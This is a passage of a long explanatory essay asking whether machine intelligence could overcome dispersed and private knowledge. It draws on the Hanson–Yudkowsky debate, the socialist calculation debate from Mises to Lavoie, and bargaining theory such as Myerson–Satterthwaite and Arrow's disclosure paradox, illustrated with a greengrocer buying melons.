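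### Gwern's reply about tools

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made the best reply to Szabo in the comments under his post. Gwern first argued that AIXI would specialise, because each observation rules out more of the worlds it might be in. Szabo answered that it would start hopelessly late, because hundreds of thousands of people had already invented efficient methods for special conditions. He thought such a slow learner would at best add one more narrow skill to theirs.

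Gwern then pointed out that people, who are very inefficient general intelligences, already operate all those specialised tools. No one understands more than a tiny part of what goes on inside a computer, yet people use computers well by trying things and keeping what seems to work. Gwern saw no reason a machine couldn't learn to do the same, and then do it better. It would only have to earn more than it cost to run, not outperform every specialist.

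Szabo denied that people are general learners. He described the human mind as a collection of special-purpose methods, some inherited and many picked up from parents, schools and jobs. He may well be right, but he has granted most of what Gwern's argument requires. If a collection of special methods can learn to use a spreadsheet, a lathe or a chess program, then a machine with a similar collection could too, whether or not we call it "general".

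Gwern's later essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* addresses the broader worry that many useful problems become impossibly hard as they grow. One example is finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which nobody knows how to do quickly in the worst cases. But by 2007 researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. People can also accept a nearly right answer or change the problem, as warehouse owners do when they put barcodes on the floor so that robots can always determine their location. The essay also suggests giving up generality and specialising, so Gwern and Szabo partly agree, though Gwern expects the general learner to choose the specialised method.

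### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and design

The economist Robin Hanson gave a more careful version of the case for accumulated knowledge. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on a blog they shared in 2008, and again in person in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchanges. Their main subject was whether a single AI project, perhaps in somebody's basement, could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. Much of that depended on how much of a mind's ability comes from its architecture, meaning its general design, and how much from its content, meaning the facts, routines and strategies it has built up.

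Hanson thought ability came mostly from accumulated knowledge. He compared a mind to New York, a city with many faults in its layout. Somebody could build a better-planned city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from the many people doing particular things in it. He also said that most innovation consists of small improvements by many people who build on one another's work across a whole economy, so an isolated machine would have to outdo all of them together.

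Yudkowsky thought a mind's design mattered most. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as people and have had just as long to accumulate content, but they don't outperform people in any branch of science. He argued that a fairly small difference in design let people produce in hours the kind of content that had taken evolution millions of years. He guessed that researchers needed about ten more deep insights to build a machine that thinks as people do.

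Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer than this suggests. Yudkowsky wrote that a well-designed mind would still need some data, though less than a person, and he expected his machine to take a great deal of existing knowledge from the internet. Hanson accepted that machines would eventually hold most of what people know. They disagreed about how fast a better design could absorb or recreate that content, and whether a few big insights would be enough to produce that design. Hanson pointed out that if a better design turned out to consist of a million little pieces, it would be much the same as content.

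In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson attributed humans' advantage over chimpanzees to culture. He said that people became modestly better at watching others, copying them and controlling their own hands and voices. Once those abilities passed a threshold, knowledge that used to die with its owner could accumulate. He deferred to the research on human evolution for this, and much of that research supports him.

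### Two explorers at Cooper's Creek

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich set out much of the evidence in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). He cites tests in which two-year-olds did about as well as chimpanzees on problems of space, quantity and cause, but were far better at learning from other people. He also collects cases of intelligent, well-equipped explorers who starved in places where local people lived well.

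One of these is the expedition that Robert Burke and William Wills led across Australia. In 1861 they and a third man, John King, ran short of food at Cooper's Creek, the home of the Yandruwandha people. The Yandruwandha gave them fish and cakes made from the ground spore cases of a fern called nardoo. The explorers found the fern, worked out how to make flour from it and ate large amounts, but they kept getting weaker. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived until a rescue party came.

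Nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The Yandruwandha prepared it with plenty of water, which seems to have made it much safer, but the explorers had copied only part of the method. Hunger and scurvy may also have contributed to the deaths. Neither group could have explained the danger, because vitamins were unknown in 1861. Henrich argues that methods like this one develop over many generations of copying and small changes, and that a clever individual can't work them out on the spot.

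But the explorers were malnourished and had only weeks and no laboratory. Chemists isolated vitamin B1 in 1926, and scientists later identified the enzyme and explained the deaths. That explanation took decades of systematic reasoning with instruments and experiments, and generations of nardoo-eaters had never found or needed it. The explorers could also have asked for more help. Burke had soured relations by firing over the head of a man who took a piece of oilcloth, and King lived because he joined the people who knew what to do. The case is therefore good evidence that brainpower can't quickly replace inherited knowledge, but much weaker evidence that a machine would fail if it could read that knowledge or question the people who have it.

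### Where language models get their ability

Language models count against Szabo's view. A single model can draft a lease, find a fault in a program and explain a blood test, and companies sell it for work that he expected to go to thousands of separate programs. Specialised software is still better at many narrow tasks. A chess engine, for example, easily beats a language model at chess. But a model can run the chess engine or write a small program for the task, as Gwern predicted.

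It is harder to say whether Hanson or Yudkowsky predicted better overall. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, an essay written soon after GPT-4's release in 2023, goes through their predictions one at a time. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project whose staff entered some 25 million facts about the world by hand. Hanson had thought it promising, whereas Yudkowsky said it understood almost nothing, and modern AI has made no use of it. Hanson did better on computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a 2008 desktop computer could probably run a mind as intelligent as a person's, but progress since 2012 has needed vastly more computing power than that.

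Language models also depend on a huge store of human writing, as Hanson would expect. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* notes that the report on Google's PaLM 2 model credited 18 people with work on the data, more than it credited with designing the model. The shortage of old text that holds back historical models such as talkie is further evidence of this dependence on human writing.

But design has mattered too. A transformer can learn from ordinary prose, while Cyc needed people to translate every fact into its own notation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much better methods introduced between 2012 and 2023 reduced the computing needed to train AI to the same level. They could account for a nearly 7,000-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from replacing an older kind of network with the transformer. That looks like one of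 Yudkowsky's big insights. But the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing, so it would have helped far less for somebody in a basement with little computing power. The orbit experiments of Liu and colleagues are also evidence for the importance of design, since three changes to the model and its training were enough to get a law of nature from the same kind of data.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training strengthens those that earn a reward, is the best evidence that machines can do without human examples. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player in the world without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, since the program had played better because it didn't use centuries of human Go knowledge. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed for narrow tools making fast progress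 without much content.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied the method to a language model. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems and rewarded correct answers, without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. The model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. But the model already had knowledge from earlier training on 14.8 trillion tokens.

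Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) then asked whether this kind of training gave models new abilities or only made them more reliable. They let the original models try each problem many times, sometimes hundreds, and found that these models eventually solved at least as many problems as the retrained ones. That suggested the models had already learned the ability from text. Later in 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia found that longer training let a model solve some puzzles that the original never solved, even with many tries. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so they can do more than repeat what people have written.

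Hanson was therefore right that content matters a great deal, but he greatly overestimated how long machines would take to acquire it. In the 2019 interview, he told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. Models could learn so much so quickly because people had already written it down, and they could go beyond it fastest where a computer can check an answer immediately. The greengrocer's customers have written down very little about what they will buy on Friday, and a machine could test only a few prices a week on them.

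## Dispersed knowledge and the work that prices do

The greengrocer's customers don't have to write down what they want, because she can see what they buy at each price. Economists spent much of the twentieth century arguing over whether a government could run a whole economy without such prices. Hayek's knowledge problem came out of that argument, which historians call the socialist calculation debate. Szabo used Hayek's ideas to argue against general machine intelligence, but Hayek was writing about planning boards, and his argument against them may not work against machine intelligence.

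### Mises, Lange and the planning board

The debate began in Vienna after the First World War. The economist Lynne Kiesling recounts it in *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post in her newsletter, Knowledge Problem. Otto Neurath thought the war had shown that a government could plan a complex economy, and that people might not even need money. Ludwig von Mises disagreed in a 1920 essay, available in English from the Mises Institute as *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*.

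Mises accepted that a socialist state could have money and prices for the things people consume. If everyone received coupons for beer, lemonade and cigars, drinkers would swap with teetotallers, and the swaps would show how much people valued each thing. But the state would own all the mines, machines and land and would never sell them, so these would have no prices. A lone farmer can choose between keeping more cattle and hunting more without using money, because he can see what he would give up for each, but a planner can't choose this way between damming a river for electricity and extending a coal mine. Suppose the dam needs 50,000 tonnes of cement and 300 engineers, while the mine needs 4,000 tonnes of steel and 900 miners. Technical experts could tell the planner that both projects would work, but not which would take more away from everything else people want. With prices for cement,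 steel and labour, a clerk could add up the two bills and compare them.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied to Mises in 1936 and 1937, crediting him with raising the problem. *Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) describes Lange's solution. Lange argued that prices don't have to come from sales, because planners only need to know how much of one thing they must give up to get another. A central board would announce a price for every input. Factory managers would then choose the cheapest combination of inputs at those prices and expand output until making one more unit cost as much as its price. The economist Abba Lerner made a similar proposal.

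The board would then correct its prices by trial and error. Suppose it sets steel at £200 a tonne, and managers ask for 120 tonnes while the mills make 90. It raises the price to £300, and now managers ask for 80 tonnes and the mills make 110. It then tries £250, and both figures are 100. The board has found the right price without knowing how the mills make steel or what the managers use it for.

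Lange's scheme therefore leaves a lot of knowledge with the people who have it, so the fact that knowledge is dispersed is not enough to refute it. Hayek's replies to Lange were more practical. He argued that prices announced from the centre would lag behind constantly changing conditions, and that the state would need an army of inspectors to check the managers' figures. Cottrell and Cockshott, who defend planning, add a difficulty they take from the economist Don Lavoie, which arises while the board is still searching for the right price. If managers want 120 tonnes of steel and only 90 exist, a market gives the steel to whoever will pay most, but in Lange's economy some managers can't carry out their plans, and the factories waiting for their products go short as well.

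Many economists thought for decades that Lange had won. Lavoie argued in the 1980s that the two sides had been addressing different questions. Lange had shown how planners might balance supply and demand when tastes and techniques stay the same, whereas Mises and Hayek were interested in how people adjust when these keep changing.

### Empty ships and half-idle machines

Hayek (1945) wrote in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that if somebody had all the relevant information about what people want and what resources exist, the remaining problem would be "purely one of logic", so brainpower would be enough. But the facts are dispersed, and what each person knows is often incomplete or contradicts what somebody else believes.

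The facts Hayek had in mind are mostly humble. A shipper earns a living from knowing which cargo ships are about to sail half empty. An estate agent knows which houses are available this week. Someone in a factory knows that a machine stands idle on Thursdays. Hayek thought that using such facts was as valuable to society as knowing a better technique, and he complained that people looked down on this use of knowledge. Local knowledge matters because circumstances change. If every week were the same, a central office could draw up one good plan and keep to it.

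Hayek also doubted that anyone could send local knowledge to the centre as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ. A central office might record that Leeds has 40 crates of peaches and leave out that six of them will be too soft to sell by Saturday. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" had to make decisions that depend on such details. That person knows little about the rest of the economy but, Hayek argued, can learn most of what he needs to know from prices.

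### A shortage of tin

Hayek explained this with an example in which tin becomes scarce because, somewhere in the world, a source of supply has gone or somebody has found a new use for it. The table adds imaginary people to his example, after a flood closes a mine and the price of tin rises by a quarter.

| Person | What they learn | What they do | What they don't need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
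| A trader who deals with the mine | The mine has flooded | Buys tin elsewhere, which pushes up the price | Who uses tin, and for what |
| A maker of food cans | Tin costs a quarter more | Coats cans more thinly and makes some from aluminium | That a mine has flooded |
| A maker of window frames | Aluminium costs slightly more | Wastes less aluminium | That the rise has anything to do with tin |
| The owner of a closed tin mine | Tin now sells for more than it would cost to dig out | Reopens the mine | Which other mines have closed, and who is short of tin |

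Only the trader knows about the flood, yet people who have never heard of the mine use less tin or supply more of it. Hayek called this a marvel, and said he chose the word to shock readers who took prices for granted.

Prices greatly reduce the information a buyer needs. Suppose the price of tin could take any of 1,024 equally likely values. Learning the price gives the can maker 10 bits of information, while describing every mine, ship and factory that affects it would take many billions of bits. Ten bits are enough only because he already knows his own factory, which is why Hayek wanted him to make the decision.

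Hayek went a little too far in saying that the cause of the shortage doesn't matter. A can maker considering spending £2 million on machinery for aluminium cans needs to know whether tin will stay expensive. Today's price could be the same whether miners can pump out the flooded mine in a month or have lost it for good. He might look up the price traders will pay for tin delivered in a year, which would give him part of the answer, but he would probably also want to read about the flood.

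Economists later proved part of Hayek's claim mathematically. Leonid Hurwicz summarised the results in a comment printed with Kirzner's *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem* (1984). In what Hurwicz calls a classical economy, perfectly competitive prices lead to an efficient result while passing the smallest possible number of variables between the participants. But a classical economy has no pollution, no public goods such as national defence, and no industries in which bigger producers have lower costs per unit. Software is one such industry, since a company can copy a program for almost nothing once it has written it. Economists have found examples of industries with these falling costs in which no decentralised system with a finite number of variables can be efficient.

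### Two readings of the knowledge problem

Hayek's 1945 essay mostly describes knowledge that somebody already has, such as a trader's knowledge of a flood or a factory hand's knowledge of an idle machine. On one reading, the planner's difficulty is that collecting all these facts takes a lot of work and that they go out of date before they arrive. Hayek wrote that it was "just conceptually possible" for a single mind with all the information to arrive at the solution that the market reaches.

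Better machines clearly help with that kind of difficulty. In a 1967 essay, Lange asked why planners shouldn't simply put the equations for a whole economy into a computer and have the answer in less than a second. He called the market a computing device from before electronics. He was right about the arithmetic, at least for simple equations. Hayek had once stressed how hard it would be to solve thousands of equations, and an ordinary laptop now solves a thousand linear ones in well under a second. But a fast solution is no use if the figures are old. If a report on the peaches takes a week to reach the centre and peaches keep for three days, the plan will be for fruit that has already gone bad, however fast the computer is. The reports have to get faster too, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig examine whether collecting so much information at one centre is worthwhile.

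Lavoie and Israel Kirzner argue instead that competition produces knowledge that nobody had before, so a planner has nothing to collect, however good the sensors are. Hayek himself moved toward this view. *Competition as a Discovery Procedure* (Hayek, 2002), the English version of a 1968 lecture, treats competition as a way to discover facts that would otherwise stay unknown "or at least would not be used". The words about use still fit the view that competition gathers existing knowledge, so he never quite chose between the two.

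In Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, Kiesling says she wouldn't know what she would pay for a can of grapefruit-flavoured sparkling water if asked out of the blue. She finds out at an airport, where a can costs $1.99 and the water fountain is free, or at a café after walking five miles in the heat. A survey the week before could not have collected her answer, because she didn't have one yet. But the survey might have come close, since people's choices may be predictable even before they have made up their minds. A shop with records of a million hot afternoons could predict fairly well how many walkers will pay $1.49, even if none of them could say so in advance.

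### Alertness

Kirzner's version is harder to answer with more data. Suppose you want to speak to a colleague, realise you don't have her phone number and look for it. You may search efficiently and still waste your time, because she is sitting in the same room or is the wrong person to ask. Searching fills gaps that people know about, but Kirzner argued that planners also have gaps they don't know about, and that no plan can include a search for something the planner has never thought of.

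Kirzner called the ability to notice such things alertness, and thought the prospect of profit encouraged it. If peaches cost £2 a kilo in one street and £3 in the next, somebody will eventually notice, buy in the cheaper street and sell in the other until the prices are close. He stressed that wrong prices prompt this trading. In the tin example, the price already reflects the shortage, and people only have to respond to it. Kirzner thought that starting from such accurate prices assumed what needed explaining, since dispersed knowledge makes it difficult for a market to arrive at them.

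Hurwicz judged Kirzner's case for markets "not proven". He replied that everyone acts on incomplete information, and that economists have good theories of how to search and decide under uncertainty. He also pointed out that the theorems about efficient markets apply only once prices have settled, and that in some models they never settle, even under perfect competition.

An ideal reasoner such as Hutter's AIXI would already be considering every computable world. Any real machine will consider only some of the possibilities, as people do, but it might consider far more than people can. Kirzner's best-known story suggests how valuable that could be.

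### The marbles and the Walkman

*AI won't fix central planning*, a 2026 essay from the Cosmos Institute, which trains and funds people building AI, tells the story of a mother who can't calm her teething child. A travelling salesman offers her a bright toy for five dollars, and the child is delighted. She then sees that it is only some marbles in a clear plastic container, which she could have made in her own kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but hadn't thought to act on them. Kirzner (2005), in *Information-Knowledge and Action-Knowledge*, distinguishes knowledge of facts from a higher level of knowledge that leads a person to act. The essay concludes that a planner who collected every fact in the economy would still have only the lower level.

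But the story is a poor example of knowledge that didn't exist before. The mother had the marbles and the container and knew that babies like bright things that rattle. She lacked only the idea of combining them, and brainpower ought to supply ideas. A kitchen with 100 objects has 4,950 possible pairs. A tired parent won't go through them, but a machine could do so in moments and suggest the few most likely to please a baby. It would still have to give the baby the toy to see whether it worked.

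The essay's other main example, the Sony Walkman, is better. Akio Morita, a co-founder of Sony, launched it in 1979 against objections from the rest of the company. Sony's surveys had consistently suggested that nobody wanted a tape player that couldn't record. According to the Cosmos Institute, no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted could have led to the Walkman, because people came to want it partly because it existed. Lange had similarly written that the television industry created the demand for television sets.

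Morita did have evidence. He had seen people carrying large stereos to the beach and listening to music in their cars, and he inferred that they would like to take music everywhere. The surveys were evidence too, but he correctly judged them to be weaker. A good reasoner with the same observations might have made the same guess, but it would still have been a guess, and companies make plenty of bad ones. Three years earlier, Sony had launched the Elcaset, a larger and better-sounding cassette, and hardly anyone bought it. According to Sony's own history, customers bought about 3,000 of the first 30,000 Walkmans in July 1979, the first month of sales, so the surveys still seemed right. The rest sold by the end of August.

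How far brainpower could have replaced that trial depends on what was missing. Perhaps people in 1979 were already disposed to like music on the move and nobody had found out, in which case a good enough model of people might have predicted the sales. Or perhaps the outcome was still open, because seeing other people with headphones on influenced each buyer. In 2006 the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues published an experiment that separates these possibilities. They offered 48 songs by little-known bands to about 14,000 people and divided many of them into eight groups, whose members could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The groups chose different hits, and one song came first in one group and 40th in another. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, so quality partly predicted success, but early chance differences grew as people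 followed one another. Small differences grow in a similar way in the weather, and in both cases they would soon limit even a more intelligent forecaster.

New products also make old knowledge obsolete. The Walkman changed what rival manufacturers and record companies needed to know about their customers. Witt (2013), in *Competition as an Ambiguous Discovery Procedure*, accepts that competition both uses and creates knowledge, but argues that innovation's effects are so unpredictable that its benefits are ambiguous. As innovation continues, existing records become less useful for predicting the economy.

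### Whether a machine could run the trials

The creation reading does not require a person to create the knowledge. If a machine tried an unusual price in the greengrocer's shop, the result would be as new to the world as if she had tried it herself. Hayek's examples of people with special local knowledge included the trader who profits from price differences between places, and computer programs now do much of that work in financial markets.

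A planner could also run trials. Cottrell and Cockshott suggest that a socialist economy could set aside a share of its labour as an "innovation budget" for people with new ideas, divided between two or more agencies so that an inventor rejected by one could try another. This answers the claim that only capitalists can experiment, but it also shows why Lavoie valued rivalry. Planners who want several independent judges, each with resources to commit, have started to rebuild part of the market they meant to replace. Morita could overrule his surveys because he helped run the company, but someone lower down with the same idea would have needed a rival firm to hire them.

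Kiesling objects that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because it doesn't care which outcome it gets, so people have to tell it what matters. This limits a machine meant to work out what a whole society should want. It matters much less for a machine running a shop, because the owner can tell it to make a profit within the law, as she would tell a hired manager. Customers still decide what they value and show it by paying.

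The Cosmos Institute makes the related objection that a machine can find patterns only within the framework somebody has given it, and won't notice when its categories stop fitting. A bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower relies on years of experience and tacit knowledge, and she risks her reputation if she is mistaken. But managers also miss such moments, and a market doesn't depend on each of them noticing. A lender with the wrong categories loses money to one with better categories, whether the lender is a person or a program. The Institute also says in its essay that AI excels at chess but does badly at games of complicated social reasoning. A commenter on the essay replied, fairly, that predictions of this form "have not had a great decade".

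The essay is more persuasive about the burden of proof. An entrepreneur who guesses wrong loses his own capital, whereas a society that scraps its prices can't easily reverse the decision, so people who propose scrapping them should have to show that their system works. This demand applies with much less force to someone who wants to let machines trade inside a market, because nobody has to dismantle anything to try it, and the owners can switch the machines off if they turn out to be bad at business.

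### One planner or many machines

Hayek's argument shows that a single planner can't use local facts it lacks, or recover them by thinking harder about summary statistics that leave them out. This is a narrower claim than that planning is impossible. Hayek added that even a planner with all the facts would need an index number for each resource, showing how much of the others it was worth, so it would have to invent prices for its own use. On the creation reading, some facts also don't exist until somebody tries something, so a planner who allows few trials will learn little. The argument doesn't assume that the planner is unintelligent, so it still applies to a very intelligent machine in the same position.

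The argument from dispersed knowledge doesn't settle how large a planner can usefully be. Kirzner described each firm as an island of central planning within a market. He expected firms to grow until the loss of knowledge from planning outweighed its advantages. If machines make knowledge easier to handle, firms might grow much larger without ever replacing the whole market. Hurwicz noted that nobody had proved competition would lead firms to the best size, since a firm may also grow to gain a monopoly.

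The argument casts almost no doubt on what many capable machines could do in a market. Lavoie, who had a degree in computer science, wrote in 1985 that even if supercomputers surpassed people in every mental power, they would achieve more by competing than by following a single plan. In the passage, which Cory Massimino quotes on Econlib, he extended this to minds "whether human or not". Lavoie was one of the strongest critics of planning, yet he allowed for superhuman intelligence and objected only to putting one machine in charge. His argument supports Hanson's doubts about a lone AI project, but it gives no reason to think that a million machines, each with its own shop or laboratory and able to buy from the others, would lack the knowledge to transform an economy.

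They would still have to wait for some of it, since even a thousand shops testing different prices at once need customers to come in. Copies of one program might also make much the same guesses. In Kirzner's account, the market relies on somebody noticing what everyone else has missed, and copies with the same training could all miss it. Their owners could train them differently, though it is unclear how much variety that would add. A machine bargaining for the fruit wholesaler would have the same reason as he does to hide the lowest price he would accept.

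## Private information that its holders have reason to withhold

Suppose the greengrocer wants the last melon on the wholesaler's stand, and each sends a machine that reasons flawlessly to bargain over it. The melon is worth 60p to her and he would take anything over 40p, so a sale at 50p would suit them both. They may still fail to agree, because each machine has only its own side's figure and can get a better price by misstating it. Economists have proved that no set of bargaining rules removes this problem completely.

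### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, considered a seller with one item and a single buyer. They assumed that:

- Each trader knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only the range and likelihood of the other's possible valuations.
- The two valuations are independent, so knowing one gives no clue to the other.
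- Each valuation could fall anywhere in its range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Either trader can refuse to take part, and will refuse if they expect to lose by it.
- Both care only about their average gain, measured in money, and nobody else puts money in.

They proved that under these conditions no bargaining procedure can ensure that rational traders make a sale if and only if the buyer values the item more than the seller does.

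That covers haggling, sealed bids, mediators and anything else people might invent. Checking them one at a time would be impossible, but the revelation principle makes it unnecessary. Any procedure, along with the best strategy for each trader, can be replaced by a referee who privately asks both traders for their true valuations and then plays those strategies for them. The outcome is the same. If a trader could gain by lying to the referee, they could also have gained by playing differently in the original procedure, so their strategy wasn't the best one. It is therefore enough to show that no referee can both make honesty each trader's best strategy and arrange every worthwhile sale.

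In the standard example, the melon could be worth anything from nothing to £1 to the buyer and to the seller, with every value equally likely. The buyer values it more than the seller half the time, by an average of about 33p. Selling the melon whenever the buyer values it more would produce an average gain of about 17p per meeting, including meetings with no sale.

Suppose a referee did arrange all those sales. A greengrocer who values the melon at 60p would get it 60% of the time. If she claimed 59p, she would get it almost as often, on the terms meant for a 59p buyer, and each time she would be a penny better off than a real 59p buyer. To keep her honest, the referee has to let her gain about 0.6p more on average than the 59p buyer gains. The same reasoning applies to each penny down to zero, and the gains add up to *b*²/2 for a buyer with value *b* in pounds, which is 18p for the greengrocer.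 The average over all possible buyers is one-sixth of a pound. The wholesaler can profit in the same way by overstating his costs, so he must get one-sixth of a pound on average too. Together they need about 33p per meeting to stay honest, but the trade creates only about 17p on average, so somebody else would have to make up the difference.

Without a subsidy, the buyer and seller have to give up some worthwhile sales. If a sale happens only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least *t*, the average gain is (1 − *t*)²(1 + 2*t*)/6, and together they need (1 − *t*)³/3 to stay honest.

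| Smallest difference at which they trade | Average gain from trade | Average amount they need to stay honest |
|---|---|---|
| 0p | 16.7p | 33.3p |
| 10p | 16.2p | 24.3p |
| 25p | 14.1p | 14.1p |
| 50p | 8.3p | 4.2p |

The two amounts become equal at 25p, and Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other scheme without a subsidy does better on average. The average gain is exactly 9/64 of a pound, about 84% of what full efficiency would yield. The other 16% is lost because sales don't happen when she values the melon more than he does, but by less than 25p. These make up seven of every sixteen worthwhile sales, but their valuations differ by an average of only 12p, compared with 50p in the sales that go ahead.

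A simple game achieves this result. The seller and the buyer each write down a price, and if hers is higher, they trade halfway between the two. When both play as well as possible, he asks for two-thirds of his cost plus 25p, and she offers two-thirds of her value plus about 8p. If the melon costs him 40p and is worth 60p to her, he asks for 52p, she offers 48p, and it goes unsold. A more intelligent machine in her place would also offer 48p, because that is the best reply to his strategy.

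### How much bargaining loses

The melon is a fairly favourable case. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any independent valuations, the best scheme without a subsidy keeps at least half of the possible gain, and in some cases barely more than half. This is a serious waste, but a machine that loses up to half the possible gain can still do a great deal of business.

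Private information does not always prevent worthwhile trades. If the melon was certainly worth at least 55p to the buyer and at most 45p to the seller, a fixed price of 50p would always work. Myerson and Satterthwaite give another exception, in which the seller's cost is either 1 or 4, the buyer's value is either 0 or 3, and a price of 2 produces every worthwhile sale. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, dropped the assumption that an extra pound is worth the same to a person however much money they have. They found that two traders can then sometimes reach full efficiency, though this might matter only for large purchases such as a house, and hardly for a melon.

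Competition helps more. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites many results showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. With a hundred wholesalers, one who overstates his costs mostly loses customers. The problem is therefore worst when a machine needs something that only one person has.

A middleman can increase the loss. If the greengrocer and the wholesaler could trade only through a broker, the broker would profit most by allowing a sale only when the buyer's valuation exceeded the seller's by at least 50p. The total gain from trade would then be half of what full efficiency would yield, as the last row of the table shows, and the broker would keep half of it. A company that ran the only marketplace for AI agents would have the same incentive.

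In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five leading language models bargain with one another 15,000 times, each with a secret limit on the price it could accept. The most successful model, which opened with extreme offers and conceded gradually, won the largest share of the gains and closed the most deals. A model that conceded quickly did badly on both measures as a buyer. Even the best models missed some worthwhile deals. The theorem predicts this, but the experiment doesn't test it well, because some models also accepted prices that left them worse off, a mistake that better reasoning would prevent.

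### Preferences too long to report

Some difficulties would remain even if everyone told the truth. Hurwicz's result about how few numbers competitive prices need, which Segal (2006) also credits to Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter, depends on well-behaved preferences and doesn't cover things that are useful only in combination.

A phone company might want radio licences for Leeds and Bradford together but have no use for either alone. Licences for Leeds, Bradford and York form seven possible bundles, and the company may value each one differently. Thirty licences form 2<sup>30</sup> − 1 bundles, or 1,073,741,823. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that any procedure that always finds the best division between two bidders, whatever questions it asks, must also reveal a price for every bundle. This takes as many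 numbers as a full list of one bidder's valuations. Even guaranteeing a somewhat better result than selling all the licences as one lot requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of licences.

Machines can now communicate a billion numbers, which Nisan and Segal thought was beyond any human or machine. The numbers would fill about 9 gigabytes, which a fast connection can carry in a minute or two. But 60 licences would need more than a billion times as much data, so faster connections only raise the limit a little. The company would also have to work out what each bundle was worth to it.

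The proof allows for bidders whose preferences follow no pattern, but real preferences usually follow one. Nisan and Segal show that one price per item is enough if the items are substitutes in a certain strict sense, and that identical items can be allocated nearly perfectly with very little communication. A phone company presumably values bundles with a financial model, and it could send the model instead of the billion numbers. Better machines would help by finding short descriptions of complicated preferences. But the model also contains the company's costs and forecasts, which the company would rather not show to an auctioneer or a rival.

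### Predicting what people hide

A capable machine might be able to work out people's valuations without asking them. *Nonparametric Contextual Online Bilateral Trade* (2026) studies a broker who sees facts about the buyer, the seller or the item before setting each price. The broker learns from earlier trades how such facts relate to valuations.

This weakens the theorem's premises. Suppose the greengrocer's past orders and the weather forecast show that a melon is worth between 55p and 65p to her, and similar evidence puts the wholesaler's cost between 35p and 45p. A price of 50p is certain to suit both. If the evidence instead puts both figures between 45p and 55p, with every value in that range equally likely, the theorem still applies. But the best scheme loses only about a quarter of a penny on average, compared with 2.6p when either figure could be anything up to £1. Better prediction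 can make the loss arbitrarily small, provided the traders don't react to being predicted.

They have good reason to react, because it matters who makes the prediction. If the wholesaler's machine correctly predicts that the melon is worth 60p to her, he can ask for 59p. The sale still goes through, but he gets nearly all the gain. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports a test of this in simulated markets of AI agents, all of whom knew roughly how everyone's values and costs ranked. With all four models tested, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers were given the exact figures and rose when only the sellers were. Giving the figures to both sides lowered the total gains for the GPT models and Grok but improved the outcome for Gemini. Openness therefore didn't reliably help the group either, though this is weak evidence because there were only 15 markets per model.

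People who know that a machine is analysing their behaviour can also change it. Suppose the greengrocer wants one melon a week for ten weeks and would pay up to 80p for each. The wholesaler's program starts at 60p. If she buys, it raises the price to 79p from then on, because her purchase suggests she would pay more. If she refuses, it drops the price to 40p. Buying in the first week would gain her 20p that week and a penny in each of the other nine, or 29p in total. Refusing would gain her nothing that week but 40p in each of the others, or £3.60. She will therefore refuse if she knows how the program works, and the program can't then distinguish her from a customer who really wouldn't pay 60p. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

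Customers may also worry about who else will learn their valuations. *Private Learning in Bilateral Trade* (2026) notes that anyone who sees the trading rules produced by the best current algorithms can easily recover some of the valuations the algorithms learned from. It proposes differentially private algorithms, which use randomness to limit how much any one person's data affects the result. That could reassure people about leaks, but it wouldn't help a greengrocer worried about the price the wholesaler himself will charge her next week.

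Prediction therefore works best from behaviour that people don't know a machine is analysing or would lose too much by faking, and from conditions they can't control, such as the weather. The greengrocer can turn down a melon for show, but she won't move to a smaller shop just to look poor.

### Arrow's disclosure paradox

Unlike a melon, information can't be inspected by a buyer before the sale without being given away. Suppose the wholesaler has heard that a frost has ruined one grower's peaches, and he offers to tell the greengrocer which grower for £50. She can't judge whether the name is worth £50 until she hears it, and then she has no need to pay. Kenneth Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox" in the demand for information.

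Arrow noted that the paradox would disappear if sellers could keep enforceable rights over how buyers used the information. Patents provide such rights for some inventions, but he thought no law could protect information completely, because anyone who uses it productively reveals part of it. He also pointed out that buyers can judge information by what similar information has been worth in the past, which is roughly how people decide to buy a newspaper. This works poorly for unusual facts, because a wholesaler whose tip is worth £5,000 won't sell it at the going rate for tips.

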